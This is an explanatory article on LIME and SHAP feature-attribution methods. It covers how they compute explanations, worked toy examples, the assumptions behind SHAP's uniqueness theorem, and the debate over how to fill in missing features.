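# The track record of model-agnostic explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP

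## What are LIME and SHAP, and what were they built to do?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. In their general form, both vary a model's input, record how the output changes, and score each part of the input by its contribution to the result. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP has since become routine in some fields. Caterson, Lewin and Williamson reviewed 76 studies that applied such methods to patient records in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* (2024), and found that 63 used SHAP.

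### A refused loan

A bank might use a model to separate loan applicants likely to repay from those likely to default. A model that sorts cases into classes is called a classifier, and its inputs, such as income, years in the current job and number of missed payments, are called features. A training procedure, rather than a person, derives the rule for combining the features from records of past loans. The result may be an ensemble of a thousand decision trees or a neural network with millions of numerical weights. When the bank turns down an applicant with a decent salary, the loan officer can see the application and the model's output, such as a 70% predicted risk of default, but no one can usefully read the computation that connects them.

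Researchers call such a model a black box because people can query it for outputs, but its inner workings are either unavailable to them or too complicated to understand. A rejected applicant may have no access to the code, and even the bank's engineers, who have all of it, cannot say why the model rejected that applicant.

The bank could instead use a simpler model, such as a short decision tree or a regression formula, which anyone can understand by following the branches or reading the weights. LIME and SHAP, by contrast, are post-hoc methods, which means that a separate procedure computes the explanation after training and leaves the model unchanged. The bank can therefore use whatever model predicts best, but the explanation is a second description of that model and can be wrong.

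Both methods give this description as a feature attribution, a list with one number per feature. Suppose that the bank's model predicts an average default risk of 20% across all applicants and 70% for this one. An attribution might divide the 50-point difference into +35 for missed payments, +20 for a short time in the current job and −5 for income. The officer can then see that missed payments raised the predicted risk most and that income lowered it slightly. This attribution is local because it concerns a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, and the two can differ considerably. For example, the size of the requested loan may matter little across all applicants but decide the prediction for someone who asks for ten times the usual sum.

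An explanation is faithful to the extent that it correctly describes what the model does, and stable to the extent that it stays the same when someone recomputes it or alters the input slightly. An explanation can be stable without being faithful. For example, a procedure that attributed every refusal to income would be stable, but most of its explanations would be false.

Even a faithful attribution describes the model and may reveal little about the applicant's life. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) separate attribution from causal analysis, which concerns how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. The applicant can't use the +20 for a short time in the job to work out what her score would be after another year at the same firm, because her savings and salary would have changed too.

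### What LIME promised

Ribeiro and his co-authors began by distinguishing two kinds of trust. A doctor or loan officer has to decide whether to trust one prediction enough to act on it, while whoever deploys the model has to decide whether to trust it in general. People usually base the second decision on the model's accuracy on held-out data (examples set aside during training), which Ribeiro and his colleagues argued can be badly misleading.

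The LIME paper's main illustration was a classifier that sorted internet newsgroup messages into posts about Christianity and posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. LIME's scores showed that in at least one case it had relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out messages had the same pattern, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the problem, but a person with no training in machine learning could spot it immediately. On this view, explanations are meant to let people apply knowledge that the data do not contain, and often people should trust the model less as a result. The same paper reports experiments in which people used LIME's explanations to choose between classifiers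 and to repair a bad one.

A LIME explanation had to be short and simple enough for its reader to understand, and it had to be locally faithful, meaning that it matched the model's behavior on inputs close to the one being explained. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledged that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it presents the entire model. To help people decide whether to trust the model as a whole, the paper added a procedure that picks a small, varied set of predictions for a person to inspect along with their explanations.

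"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also requires the method to be model-agnostic, meaning that it needs only the model's outputs for chosen inputs and so applies to any model. Many of the best classifiers at the time were not interpretable, and the paper adds that ignoring a model's internals "provides flexibility to explain future classifiers". It later extends this broad claim to classifiers "that are yet to be proposed".

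*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives practical reasons for using explanation methods that work with any model. A bank that replaces its model can keep the same form of explanation, so its staff need no retraining. It can also compare two models in the same terms, even if one is a decision tree and the other a neural network. The explanation can also use different units from the model. For example, a text classifier may work on long lists of numbers that encode word meanings, while the explanation assigns scores to the words themselves.

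The authors acknowledged several limits. A flexible model may use one feature in different ways depending on the others, so explanations of different predictions can conflict. Where law or ethics demands an exact explanation, they accepted that using a black box might be unacceptable. The original LIME paper adds two technical cases. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", highlighting patches of the image cannot explain the label, because the colour is not specific to any patch. And LIME in its standard form fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one input, so if that behaviour is highly irregular even close by, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. The paper proposes estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user.

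To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful to the model, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers on product reviews and restricted them so that each prediction depended on at most ten known words. LIME's explanations, also limited to ten words, recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered. The test is sound because the right answer is known, but it is known only because the models were small regressions and decision trees that people could have read without LIME. The bank needs to know whether the result extends to models that nobody can read, which this test leaves open.

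### What SHAP promised

By 2017 researchers had a crowd of explanation methods and little idea how they related to each other or when to prefer one over another. Lundberg and Lee observed that six of them shared a form. Each produces a starting value plus one score per feature, and the sum approximates the model's output:

f(x) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here f(x) is the prediction, φ₀ is the output when no features are known (20% in the loan example), and the remaining terms are the scores of the m features. The six methods were LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation score features by working backwards through a neural network, and the last three methods use ideas from game theory.

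Lundberg and Lee set three conditions for the scores. Local accuracy requires them to add up exactly to the prediction. Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to score zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature contributes the same or more, regardless of the other features, its score does not fall. They showed that, once we decide how to calculate the model's output when features are absent, only one set of scores of this form meets all three conditions. These scores are the Shapley values, which divide a total among the players of a game by averaging what each player adds to every possible group. LIME with its original settings does not produce Shapley values, so it violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

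SHAP therefore made a different kind of promise from LIME. Ribeiro and his co-authors had offered a usable approximation whose settings they chose by judgement. Lundberg and Lee offered "a unified measure of feature importance", with a proof that no other scores of this form would meet their requirements. The proof is correct, but the scores depend heavily on its starting assumption about what the model outputs when a feature is absent. If income is "absent" from a loan application, a bank that fills the gap with the average income will get different scores from one that draws incomes at random from other applicants, unless the model is a simple weighted sum. Sarpong and Commey point out that every attribution method rests on choices of this kind.

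Lundberg and Lee also claimed that SHAP matches human intuition better than rival methods. They gave crowd workers simple invented cases, such as a sickness score determined by fever and cough, and asked them to divide the credit for the result. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods. This supports Shapley values as a rule for dividing credit when everyone knows how the model works. A black box is harder because the method must also infer how the model works.

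### The wider family, and the several things called SHAP

LIME and SHAP have several model-agnostic relatives. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented an early version of Anchors, which replaces LIME's and SHAP's scores with an if-then rule that is enough to keep the prediction the same. Permutation importance is a global method that shuffles one feature's values among all the cases and measures how much the model's error grows. Partial dependence, also global, traces the average prediction as one feature moves through its range while the others keep their recorded values.

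SHAP covers several algorithms, only some of which are model-agnostic. Kernel SHAP, the general version from the 2017 paper, estimates Shapley values by running the model on altered inputs. The same paper introduced Deep SHAP, which uses the layered structure of neural networks, and described faster methods for particular types of model as a promising next step. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presented one such method, TreeSHAP, which works directly from the branches of decision trees.

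| Method | What it explains | Models it works on |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | One prediction | Any |
| Anchors | One prediction, by a rule | Any |
| Kernel SHAP | One prediction | Any |
| TreeSHAP | One prediction | Decision trees and ensembles of trees |
| Deep SHAP | One prediction | Neural networks |
| Permutation importance | The whole model | Any |
| Partial dependence | The whole model, usually one feature at a time | Any |

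Kernel SHAP works from a sample of altered inputs, so its scores carry sampling noise. TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, so a study that finds its scores perfectly repeatable is not evidence about the repeatability of Kernel SHAP. Lundberg and colleagues themselves described model-agnostic methods as slow and variable. They calculated that low-noise estimates for their kidney-disease data would take almost two days of processor time for ordinary scores and over three years for scores that also separate out the joint effects of pairs of features.

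*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) reports that the most widely used variant of TreeSHAP can give different explanations for equivalent decision trees, because it fills in missing features from statistics stored along the branches. Kernel SHAP uses only a model's outputs, so two models with identical outputs get identical scores as long as it queries them on the same inputs.

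Much of the published evidence on SHAP probably concerns tree-based models. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes XGBoost, a widely used program for building tree ensembles, as a popular choice for SHAP because TreeSHAP is so efficient. Caterson and colleagues set out to review only model-agnostic methods and counted SHAP among them, yet XGBoost was the most common final model in their 76 studies. Sun, Liu and colleagues also list SHAP as model-agnostic in *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (2026), and found it most often paired with ensemble models, in 18 cases. Neither review distinguishes TreeSHAP from other SHAP algorithms.

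An author can report "SHAP values" without knowing which algorithm produced them, because the SHAP library's main entry point selects one automatically by default. That entry point offers seven algorithms, including tree and deep versions. Kernel SHAP is not among them and has its own entry point. Readers cannot rely on the methods section to identify the algorithm either. Among the patient-record studies that used SHAP or LIME, Caterson and colleagues found only one that reported its chosen settings.

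### Five tests

The promises made for LIME and SHAP in 2016 and 2017 are specific enough to check, and the loan example shows how. If the scores attribute the decision to missed payments, the model must have relied on missed payments (correctness). The bank should get the same scores if it runs the procedure again (repeatability). A bank that wants to hide its use of postcodes should not be able to keep them out of the explanation (resistance to manipulation). A loan officer who reads the scores should make better decisions than one who sees only the prediction (usefulness to people). The method should still work if the bank replaces its decision trees with a language model that reads the applicant's letter (applicability to new kinds of model).

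## How do LIME and SHAP compute an explanation?

LIME and Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, both make copies of an input with some of its features removed, run the model on each copy and fit a weighted sum to the outputs. The weights in that sum are the scores the user sees. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that both methods fit the sum by minimising squared error and differ only in how much each altered copy counts.

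A toy example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that a spam filter checks a message for two words, "free" and "prize", and counts a removed word as 0. The message contains both words, and the filter outputs 1, its highest value. Three quite different filters would do this:

| Words left in the message | Model A (needs both) | Model B (half for each) | Model C (needs either) |
|---|---|---|---|
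| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "free" only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "prize" only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Deleting "prize" gets a spammer past model A, halves model B's output and doesn't help against model C. Ideally, an explanation of the original prediction would reflect these differences.

### LIME, step by step

LIME first divides the input into pieces a person can understand. In a text these are usually words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME records the original input as a row of ones, one for each piece, and an altered copy as a row of ones and zeros. In the spam example, (1, 0) stands for the message with "free" kept and "prize" removed. A translation rule turns each row back into an input for the model, for instance by deleting every occurrence of the removed words or greying out the removed patches.

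This on/off coding limits what a score can mean. If income is one of the pieces of a loan application, its score measures the effect of using the applicant's actual income instead of whatever stands in for a missing one, not how the prediction would change if she earned slightly more. Han and colleagues therefore argue that fitting an on/off formula to a model with continuous inputs is not, strictly speaking, an approximation of the model.

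LIME then makes perturbed copies of the input. For each copy, it draws a number at random, keeps that many pieces (also chosen at random) and removes the rest. Every number is equally likely, so a ten-word message yields about as many copies with one word left as with five, although there are 10 ways to keep one word and 252 ways to keep five. The model processes each copy z, and LIME stores the output f(z) beside that copy's row of ones and zeros. Only this step involves the model, so the method works on any classifier. When there are several classes, LIME explains each one separately.

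Because the aim is to describe the model near one input, copies that resemble the original count for more. LIME gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original x:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a measure of distance, and the width σ controls how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text, which here depends on the share of words removed, and ordinary straight-line distance for images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports that the released program by default sets σ to 0.25 and divides by 2σ² instead of σ². With those settings, a ten-word message gets a weight of 0.98 if it has lost one word, 0.50 if it has lost five and 0.02 if it has lost nine.

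Finally, LIME fits a weighted sum g to the stored outputs:

g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z₁′ + w₂z₂′ + … + wₙzₙ′

Here z′ is the row of ones and zeros, w₀ is the intercept (the value of the sum when every piece is absent) and the other w's are the scores. LIME chooses the g that makes the following total as small as possible:

Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

The first part adds up the squared differences between the model's output and the formula's over all the copies, with close copies counting most. The second part, Ω, penalises complicated explanations. In the original version it is zero for formulas with up to K features and infinite for longer ones, so no explanation can use more than K. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so the method first selects K of them with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes weak weights to exactly zero, and then computes their weights by least squares.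 According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the default program fits the formula by ridge regression, which discourages large weights without forcing any to zero.

The user of LIME therefore has to choose the pieces to score, the replacement for a removed piece, the number of copies, the distance measure, its width and the cap K. Nothing in the model determines these settings. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies and K = 10 in their simulated experiments, and cut the explanations to six words in one test with volunteers. Han and colleagues object that, as far as they know, LIME's implementations don't hold back any copies to check the formula, as is normal when training a predictive model. The formula may therefore fit the quirks of a small sample.

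The spam example shows what the fit does. To keep the arithmetic short, take each of the four copies once and weight them equally, ignoring closeness for the moment. A word's score is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "free", this gives:

- Model A: (0 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5
- Model B: (0.5 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5
- Model C: (1 + 1)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5

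"Prize" gets the same scores, because the two words are interchangeable in all three models. The intercept is the average of the four outputs minus half of each score, since each word appears in half of the copies. It is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 for model A, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for model B and 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for model C. Only model B is a weighted sum, so only its formula is exact. For the full message, model A's formula gives 0.75 and model C's gives 1.25, although both models output 1.

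### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its scores from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The company wants to pay each employee according to his or her contribution, but what one person adds depends on who else is there. A second electrician may add little if the first has already turned up. The Shapley value averages what a person adds over all the groups that he or she could join:

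φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. There are n players, |S| is the size of the group and v(S) is the profit that the group makes by itself, so the second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first bracket is the group's weight, which is the probability that exactly the members of S are already there when i arrives, if the players arrive one at a time in random order. With three players, i arrives first with probability 1/3 and last with probability 1/3, and each of the other two players is the only one there before i with probability 1/6.

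In SHAP the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. Chen and colleagues point out that someone has to define this value function before a machine-learning model can be treated as a game, since most models cannot run with some features missing. How to fill in the missing features is a large question, which the spam example avoids by counting a removed word as 0.

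With two words there are only two orders of arrival, so each case has a weight of one half. For "free", the calculation is:

- Model A: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5
- Model B: ½ × (0.5 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- Model C: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

"Prize" again gets the same score. In model A, a word adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, and in model C the reverse happens, so the averages are equal. The starting value φ₀, which is the output for the empty message, is 0 in all three models, so the scores add up to the prediction of 1 in each.

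### What the uniqueness theorem assumes

Lundberg and Lee justify these scores with three conditions: local accuracy (the scores add up to the prediction), missingness (an absent feature scores zero) and consistency. Consistency compares two models with value functions v and v′. If v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) is at least as large as v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every group S, then feature i must score at least as high in the second model as in the first.

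Consistency rules out some strange behaviour. If a bank retrains its model so that missed payments raise the predicted risk by more than before, whatever else is known about the applicant, the score for missed payments can't go down. But the condition doesn't cover many pairs of models. "Free" adds more in model C than in model A when it appears alone, but less when "prize" is already present, so consistency doesn't determine which model should give it the higher score.

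Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem, that only the Shapley values meet all three conditions, is based on a result Peyton Young proved for cooperative games in 1985. Young's version also requires symmetry, which means that two features must get the same score if they make the same difference to every group. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) included symmetry among its assumptions. A year later Lundberg and Lee dropped it, arguing that consistency already implies it.

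Consistency does not guarantee that interchangeable features get equal scores, as van Batenburg (2025) showed with a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. His alternative rule removes the features one at a time in a fixed order and scores each by how far the output falls when it is removed. If "free" is removed first in model A, it scores 1, because the output drops from 1 to 0, and "prize" scores 0, because the output is already 0. These scores add up to the prediction. The rule also gives absent features a score of 0 and satisfies consistency, since each score is one of the differences that the condition compares. But the two words get different scores even though they are interchangeable, and reversing the order would reverse the scores.

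So the published theorem is false as stated, but it is easy to repair. Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley values are unique if symmetry is restored as a condition and the conditions apply only to features present in the input. Few users would object to adding symmetry. He also found wrong weights in the formula printed with the theorem. In one case with three features, that formula produces scores that add up to 1 instead of 2. This section uses the standard formula.

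The repair leaves more serious assumptions in place. The theorem takes the value function as given, and it considers only explanations that consist of a starting value and one number per feature. Shapley values may well be the best explanation of this form, but the theorem gives no reason to think that an explanation of this form describes the model well.

### Kernel SHAP

The Shapley formula looks nothing like LIME's regression. Lundberg and Lee's second theorem connects them. If one removes LIME's penalty for complexity and weights the copies in a particular way, the scores from the regression are exactly the Shapley values. A copy that keeps s of the n features gets the weight

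π(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of n. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or n, because the denominator is zero. In practice this means that the formula has to match the model exactly on the empty input and on the full one. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write these two requirements as constraints: the intercept must equal v(∅), the output with no features known, and the scores must add up to the difference between the full prediction and v(∅). The regression then has to fit only the copies in between.

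Kernel SHAP's weights differ sharply from LIME's. For a ten-word message they compare as follows, with LIME in its default text settings (only the ratios within a column matter):

| Words kept | LIME weight per copy | Kernel SHAP weight per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

LIME gives the most weight to messages that are nearly complete. Kernel SHAP gives equal weight to messages with one word missing and messages with one word left, and very little to those in between. Kernel SHAP is therefore less "local" than LIME. Its scores explain a single prediction, but they depend on the model's output for messages with almost every word removed.

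In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee tested whether the choice of weights matters in practice by explaining decision trees once with LIME's exponential weights and once with the Shapley weights. For a tree that used only 3 of 100 features, the sizes of the scores changed noticeably. For a tree that used all of its 10 features, some scores changed sign, so the same feature appeared to raise the output with one set of weights and lower it with the other.

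In the spam example, n is 2, and each of the one-word messages gets a weight of 1/2. The constraints fix φ₀ at 0 and the sum φ₁ + φ₂ at 1. For model A, both one-word messages have an output of 0, so Kernel SHAP minimises ½φ₁² + ½φ₂². For model C, both have an output of 1, so it minimises ½(φ₁ − 1)² + ½(φ₂ − 1)². Since φ₁ and φ₂ must add up to 1, both expressions are smallest when the two values are equal, so each value is 0.5 in both models.

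Unlike LIME, Kernel SHAP does not require the user to pick a distance measure or a width. The user must still choose the features, what stands in for missing ones, and the number of copies. Covert and Lee note that the SHAP software also offers an optional penalty on the scores, similar to LIME's Lasso step.

### What the scores have lost

The results for the three spam filters, with the output after deleting one word in the last row, are:

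| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP score of each word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score of each word, equally weighted fit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intercept, equally weighted fit | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Output after deleting either word | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Deleting one word removes half of the output only in model B, although a score of 0.5 for each word suggests the same for all three models. The scores don't show the interaction, which is the part of the effect that depends on both words together. The interaction equals the output for both words, minus the output for each word alone, plus the output for neither. This gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for model A, 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for model B and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for model C. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the words and adds each half to the word's effect alone, so each word's score is 0 + 0.5 in model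 A, 0.5 + 0 in model B and 1 − 0.5 in model C.

The intercept of the equally weighted fit does differ between the models. SHAP's starting value does not, because it is fixed at the output for the empty message. Ribeiro and his co-authors proposed reporting how well the sum fits for LIME, which would partly help here. The equally weighted fit accounts for all of the variation in model B's outputs but only two thirds of it in A's and C's, so reporting the fit would show readers that the scores for A and C are incomplete, but not how the two models differ.

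SHAP can also give different filters the same scores on longer messages. If a filter looks for ten words and the message contains them all, each word scores 0.1 whether the filter needs all ten, counts a tenth for each or needs any one. Yet deleting one word would leave an output of 0, 0.9 or 1, respectively. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a similar case, in which every feature receives an equal share of the prediction regardless of its value. According to the paper, Shapley values match intuition when a model adds up separate effects but are uninformative about models that do not.

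LIME's actual weights give a different result. Suppose that each of the four messages enters the fit once, with the default text weights. The full message then has a weight of 1, each one-word message about 0.50 and the empty message only 0.0003. The fit all but ignores the empty message, and the score of each word comes out at about 1 in model A, 0.5 in model B and 0 in model C. These numbers match what happens when one deletes a word. (In a real run the random draw matters as well, since a message that turns up twice counts twice.)

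The fit has only moved LIME's error elsewhere. Model A's two words now score 1 each, but the model's output is also 1, so the scores can no longer be read as shares of the prediction. The intercept is about −1 for model A and 1 for model C, although both models output 0 for an empty message. A user who sees model C's scores of 0 might think that the filter ignores both words, although they are the only words that affect its output.

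No choice of weights can avoid this. The interaction is zero in any weighted sum but 1 in model A. The sizes of the errors on the four messages must therefore total at least 1, so the sum is wrong by at least 0.25 on at least one message. Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a "no free lunch theorem". However accurate an explanation is on one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its error is at least a certain size, which depends on how far the model is from any formula of the permitted kind. They conclude that it makes no sense to look for the best explanation without first saying which altered inputs it should get right. Users make that choice through their settings in LIME, whereas Kernel SHAP's weights fix it in advance.

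### How many evaluations it takes

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. The two-word filter needs 4 evaluations, and a model with ten features needs 1,024. Twenty features need about a million evaluations and thirty need more than a billion, which would take about 12 days at a millisecond each. Averaging over many possible replacements for each missing feature requires even more. Chen and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect a shortcut that works for all models. Shortcuts do exist for particular kinds of model, such as TreeSHAP.

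A model-agnostic method therefore has to sample. One approach adds the features in random orders and averages what each one contributes. Kernel SHAP instead draws random groups of features, choosing those with large weights more often, and fits the regression to them. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, Kernel SHAP gave more accurate scores than sampling orders did for the same number of model runs. They used 50,000 samples per explanation for images of handwritten digits, whose 784 pixels form about 10²³⁶ groups.

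LIME does not attempt the full count, so its running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network, an image classifier, took about 10 minutes. Hardware and models have changed a great deal since then, so these times are only of historical interest.

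Sampling can put individual scores far from their true values, even though the constraint makes them sum to the prediction. Suppose Kernel SHAP examines model A and draws only the message with "free" in it. The output is 0, so the best fit gives "free" a score of 0, and the constraint then forces "prize" up to 1. For model C, the same draw gives "free" 1 and "prize" 0. The scores sum to the prediction for both models, but all four are wrong by 0.5, so a correct sum is not evidence that the program drew enough samples.

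As a remedy that takes little computation, Covert and Lee proposed pairing every group with its complement, the group of all the features left out. Here, sampling the message with only "free" would also add the message with only "prize", and the scores would return to 0.5 each. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that the pairing is beneficial and, in one example, obtains very accurate average results from 256 samples. More recent methods replace the weighted sum with a richer formula, such as a polynomial, and compute the Shapley values of that formula. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) counts estimators that fit a formula in this way among the most effective, although the feasible number of model runs is often orders of magnitude below 2ⁿ. Better estimators bring the scores closer to the exact Shapley values, which are the same for models A, B and C.

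## Does a SHAP value describe the model or the data?

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so a program that needs a bank model's prediction "without income" must fill in some value. Counting a removed word as 0 worked for the spam filters, but entering 0 for income gives the prediction for an applicant who earns nothing, rather than one whose income is unknown.

The rule for filling in unknown features determines the value function v(S), where S is the set of known features, and SHAP's uniqueness theorem doesn't help choose that rule. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several published methods that all compute Shapley values but use different rules. Their results differ so much that the paper calls the uniqueness result "meaningless".

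### Three ways to fill in a missing feature

| Rule | What replaces a missing income | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | One fixed value, such as the average income | The model's output with that value |
| Independent draws | The incomes of applicants picked at random | The average output over those incomes |
| Conditional draws | The incomes of applicants who match this one on the features in S | The average output over those incomes |

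A single baseline is the simplest rule, and LIME's deleted words and greyed-out patches are examples. The choice of baseline can reverse a score's sign. Suppose a bank's model is a weighted sum in which every extra $1,000 of income lowers the predicted default risk by 0.2 points. An applicant who earns $50,000 gets an income score of −2 against a baseline of $40,000, but +4 against a baseline of $70,000. Both scores are correct, since her income lowers her predicted risk relative to the first baseline and raises it relative to the second.

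Sundararajan and Najmi regard this flexibility as useful. If the baseline has the same age as a rejected applicant, age gets a score of zero, and the explanation covers only things she could change, such as getting a high school diploma. They concede that choosing a baseline takes thought and that sometimes there is no good reason to prefer one to another.

Independent draws average over many records instead of relying on one reference person. The program keeps the applicant's values for the features in S and takes the rest from other records, whether or not the combination makes sense. Some papers call this rule "interventional" or "marginal". The program can either take all the missing values from one record or draw each value separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show that these two versions disagree for a model that multiplies two features, when half the records are (0, 0) and half are (1,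 1). The average output is 0.5 with whole records and 0.25 with separate draws. Since the model outputs 1 for the input (1, 1), the scores for that input must add up to 0.5 with whole records and 0.75 with separate draws.

Conditional draws, which some papers call "observational", preserve the relationships between features. If the applicant is 22 years old, the missing value for years in work comes from other 22-year-olds, which rules out a thirty-year career.

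Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using conditional averages. Because these are hard to compute, they assume that the features are independent, which lets them draw the missing features independently of the known ones. If they also assume that the model is linear, they can replace these draws with a single baseline made of each feature's average. Kumar and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Kernel SHAP therefore estimates a different quantity from the one in SHAP's definition.

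### Two features that are always equal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small example to show what difference the rule makes. A model has two features, each 0 or 1 with even odds, and in the data they are always equal. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. For the input (1, 1), the two kinds of draws give:

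| Features in S | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of the first feature** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Score of the second feature** | **0** | **0.25** |

The rules disagree only when the second feature is known and the first is missing. Independent draws set the first feature to 0 half the time, so the average output stays at 0.5. Under the conditional rule, a second feature of 1 means the first must also be 1, so the output is 1. Under this rule, the second feature adds 0.5 if it becomes known before the first and nothing if it becomes known after, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.25.

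Conditional draws thus give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Independent draws avoid this, but they run the model on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. These inputs are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike any data the model was trained on or will be used on.

The impossible inputs do no harm in this example, but they would if the model were 11 times the first feature minus 10 times the second. Because the features are always equal, that model gives the same output as the original on every case that can occur. Conditional draws still give scores of 0.25 each, but independent draws now give 5.5 and −5. A regression on two nearly identical features can easily end up with large weights of opposite sign like these. A user who wants to know what the formula contains will prefer 5.5 and −5, but those scores will seem bizarre to someone who cares only about the model's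 behaviour on real cases.

### The argument over the two kinds of draws

Janzing and his co-authors argue that independent draws are right in principle and that SHAP's original definition, which uses conditional averages, is wrong. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers that someone types into the model. Age and years in work are connected in real applicants, but someone can change one number and leave the other alone. The inputs cause the output regardless of how the characteristics behind them are related, so an input's effect is how the output changes when someone sets that input and the rest keep their usual distribution. Independent draws calculate this effect. On this view, researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately are making it worse.

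Janzing and colleagues support the argument with experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements of human movement. They take the correct score to be the feature's weight times its distance from the average, and independent draws came closer to that score than conditional draws did. But for a linear model, this is also the formula for the score under independent draws. The experiments show how far conditional scores can be from it, but they can't establish which quantity a user should want.

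Sundararajan and Najmi also object on practical grounds that conditional draws can give every feature the same score, whatever the model does. This happens when the program looks for matches in the training data and every value in the input is unique. Fixing any one feature then leaves only one record, the input itself, so the first feature fixed gets all the credit, and averaging over all orderings gives every feature an equal share. Measurements recorded to several decimal places can easily produce this situation.

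Sundararajan and Najmi tested the conditional rule on a model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features, using data on 442 patients. The fitted model used only three features, yet the other seven also received scores. A tiny amount of random noise in the data would have made all ten scores identical. Counting near matches as matches reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be. Sundararajan and Najmi also worry about fairness audits. If a bank has removed a feature from its model and an explanation still gives that feature a large score, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

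Fairness can also be a reason to use conditional draws. A bank that removes race from its model but keeps postcodes may still treat applicants differently by race. Independent draws always give race a score of zero in such a model, while conditional draws may reveal its connection to the model's output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, demonstrate this with a model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index is not an input, but it gets a noticeable score under the conditional rule because it is correlated with the inputs. They add that a simple check of correlations can also find inputs that stand in for an excluded feature.

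Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". They object to independent draws because these rely on the model's outputs for cases it has learned very little about. Suppose a loan model takes debt, income and the ratio of debt to income as inputs. When the program keeps the first two and draws the third from someone else, the ratio almost always does not match the other two numbers. The model still returns an output, which becomes part of the explanation for an ordinary applicant.

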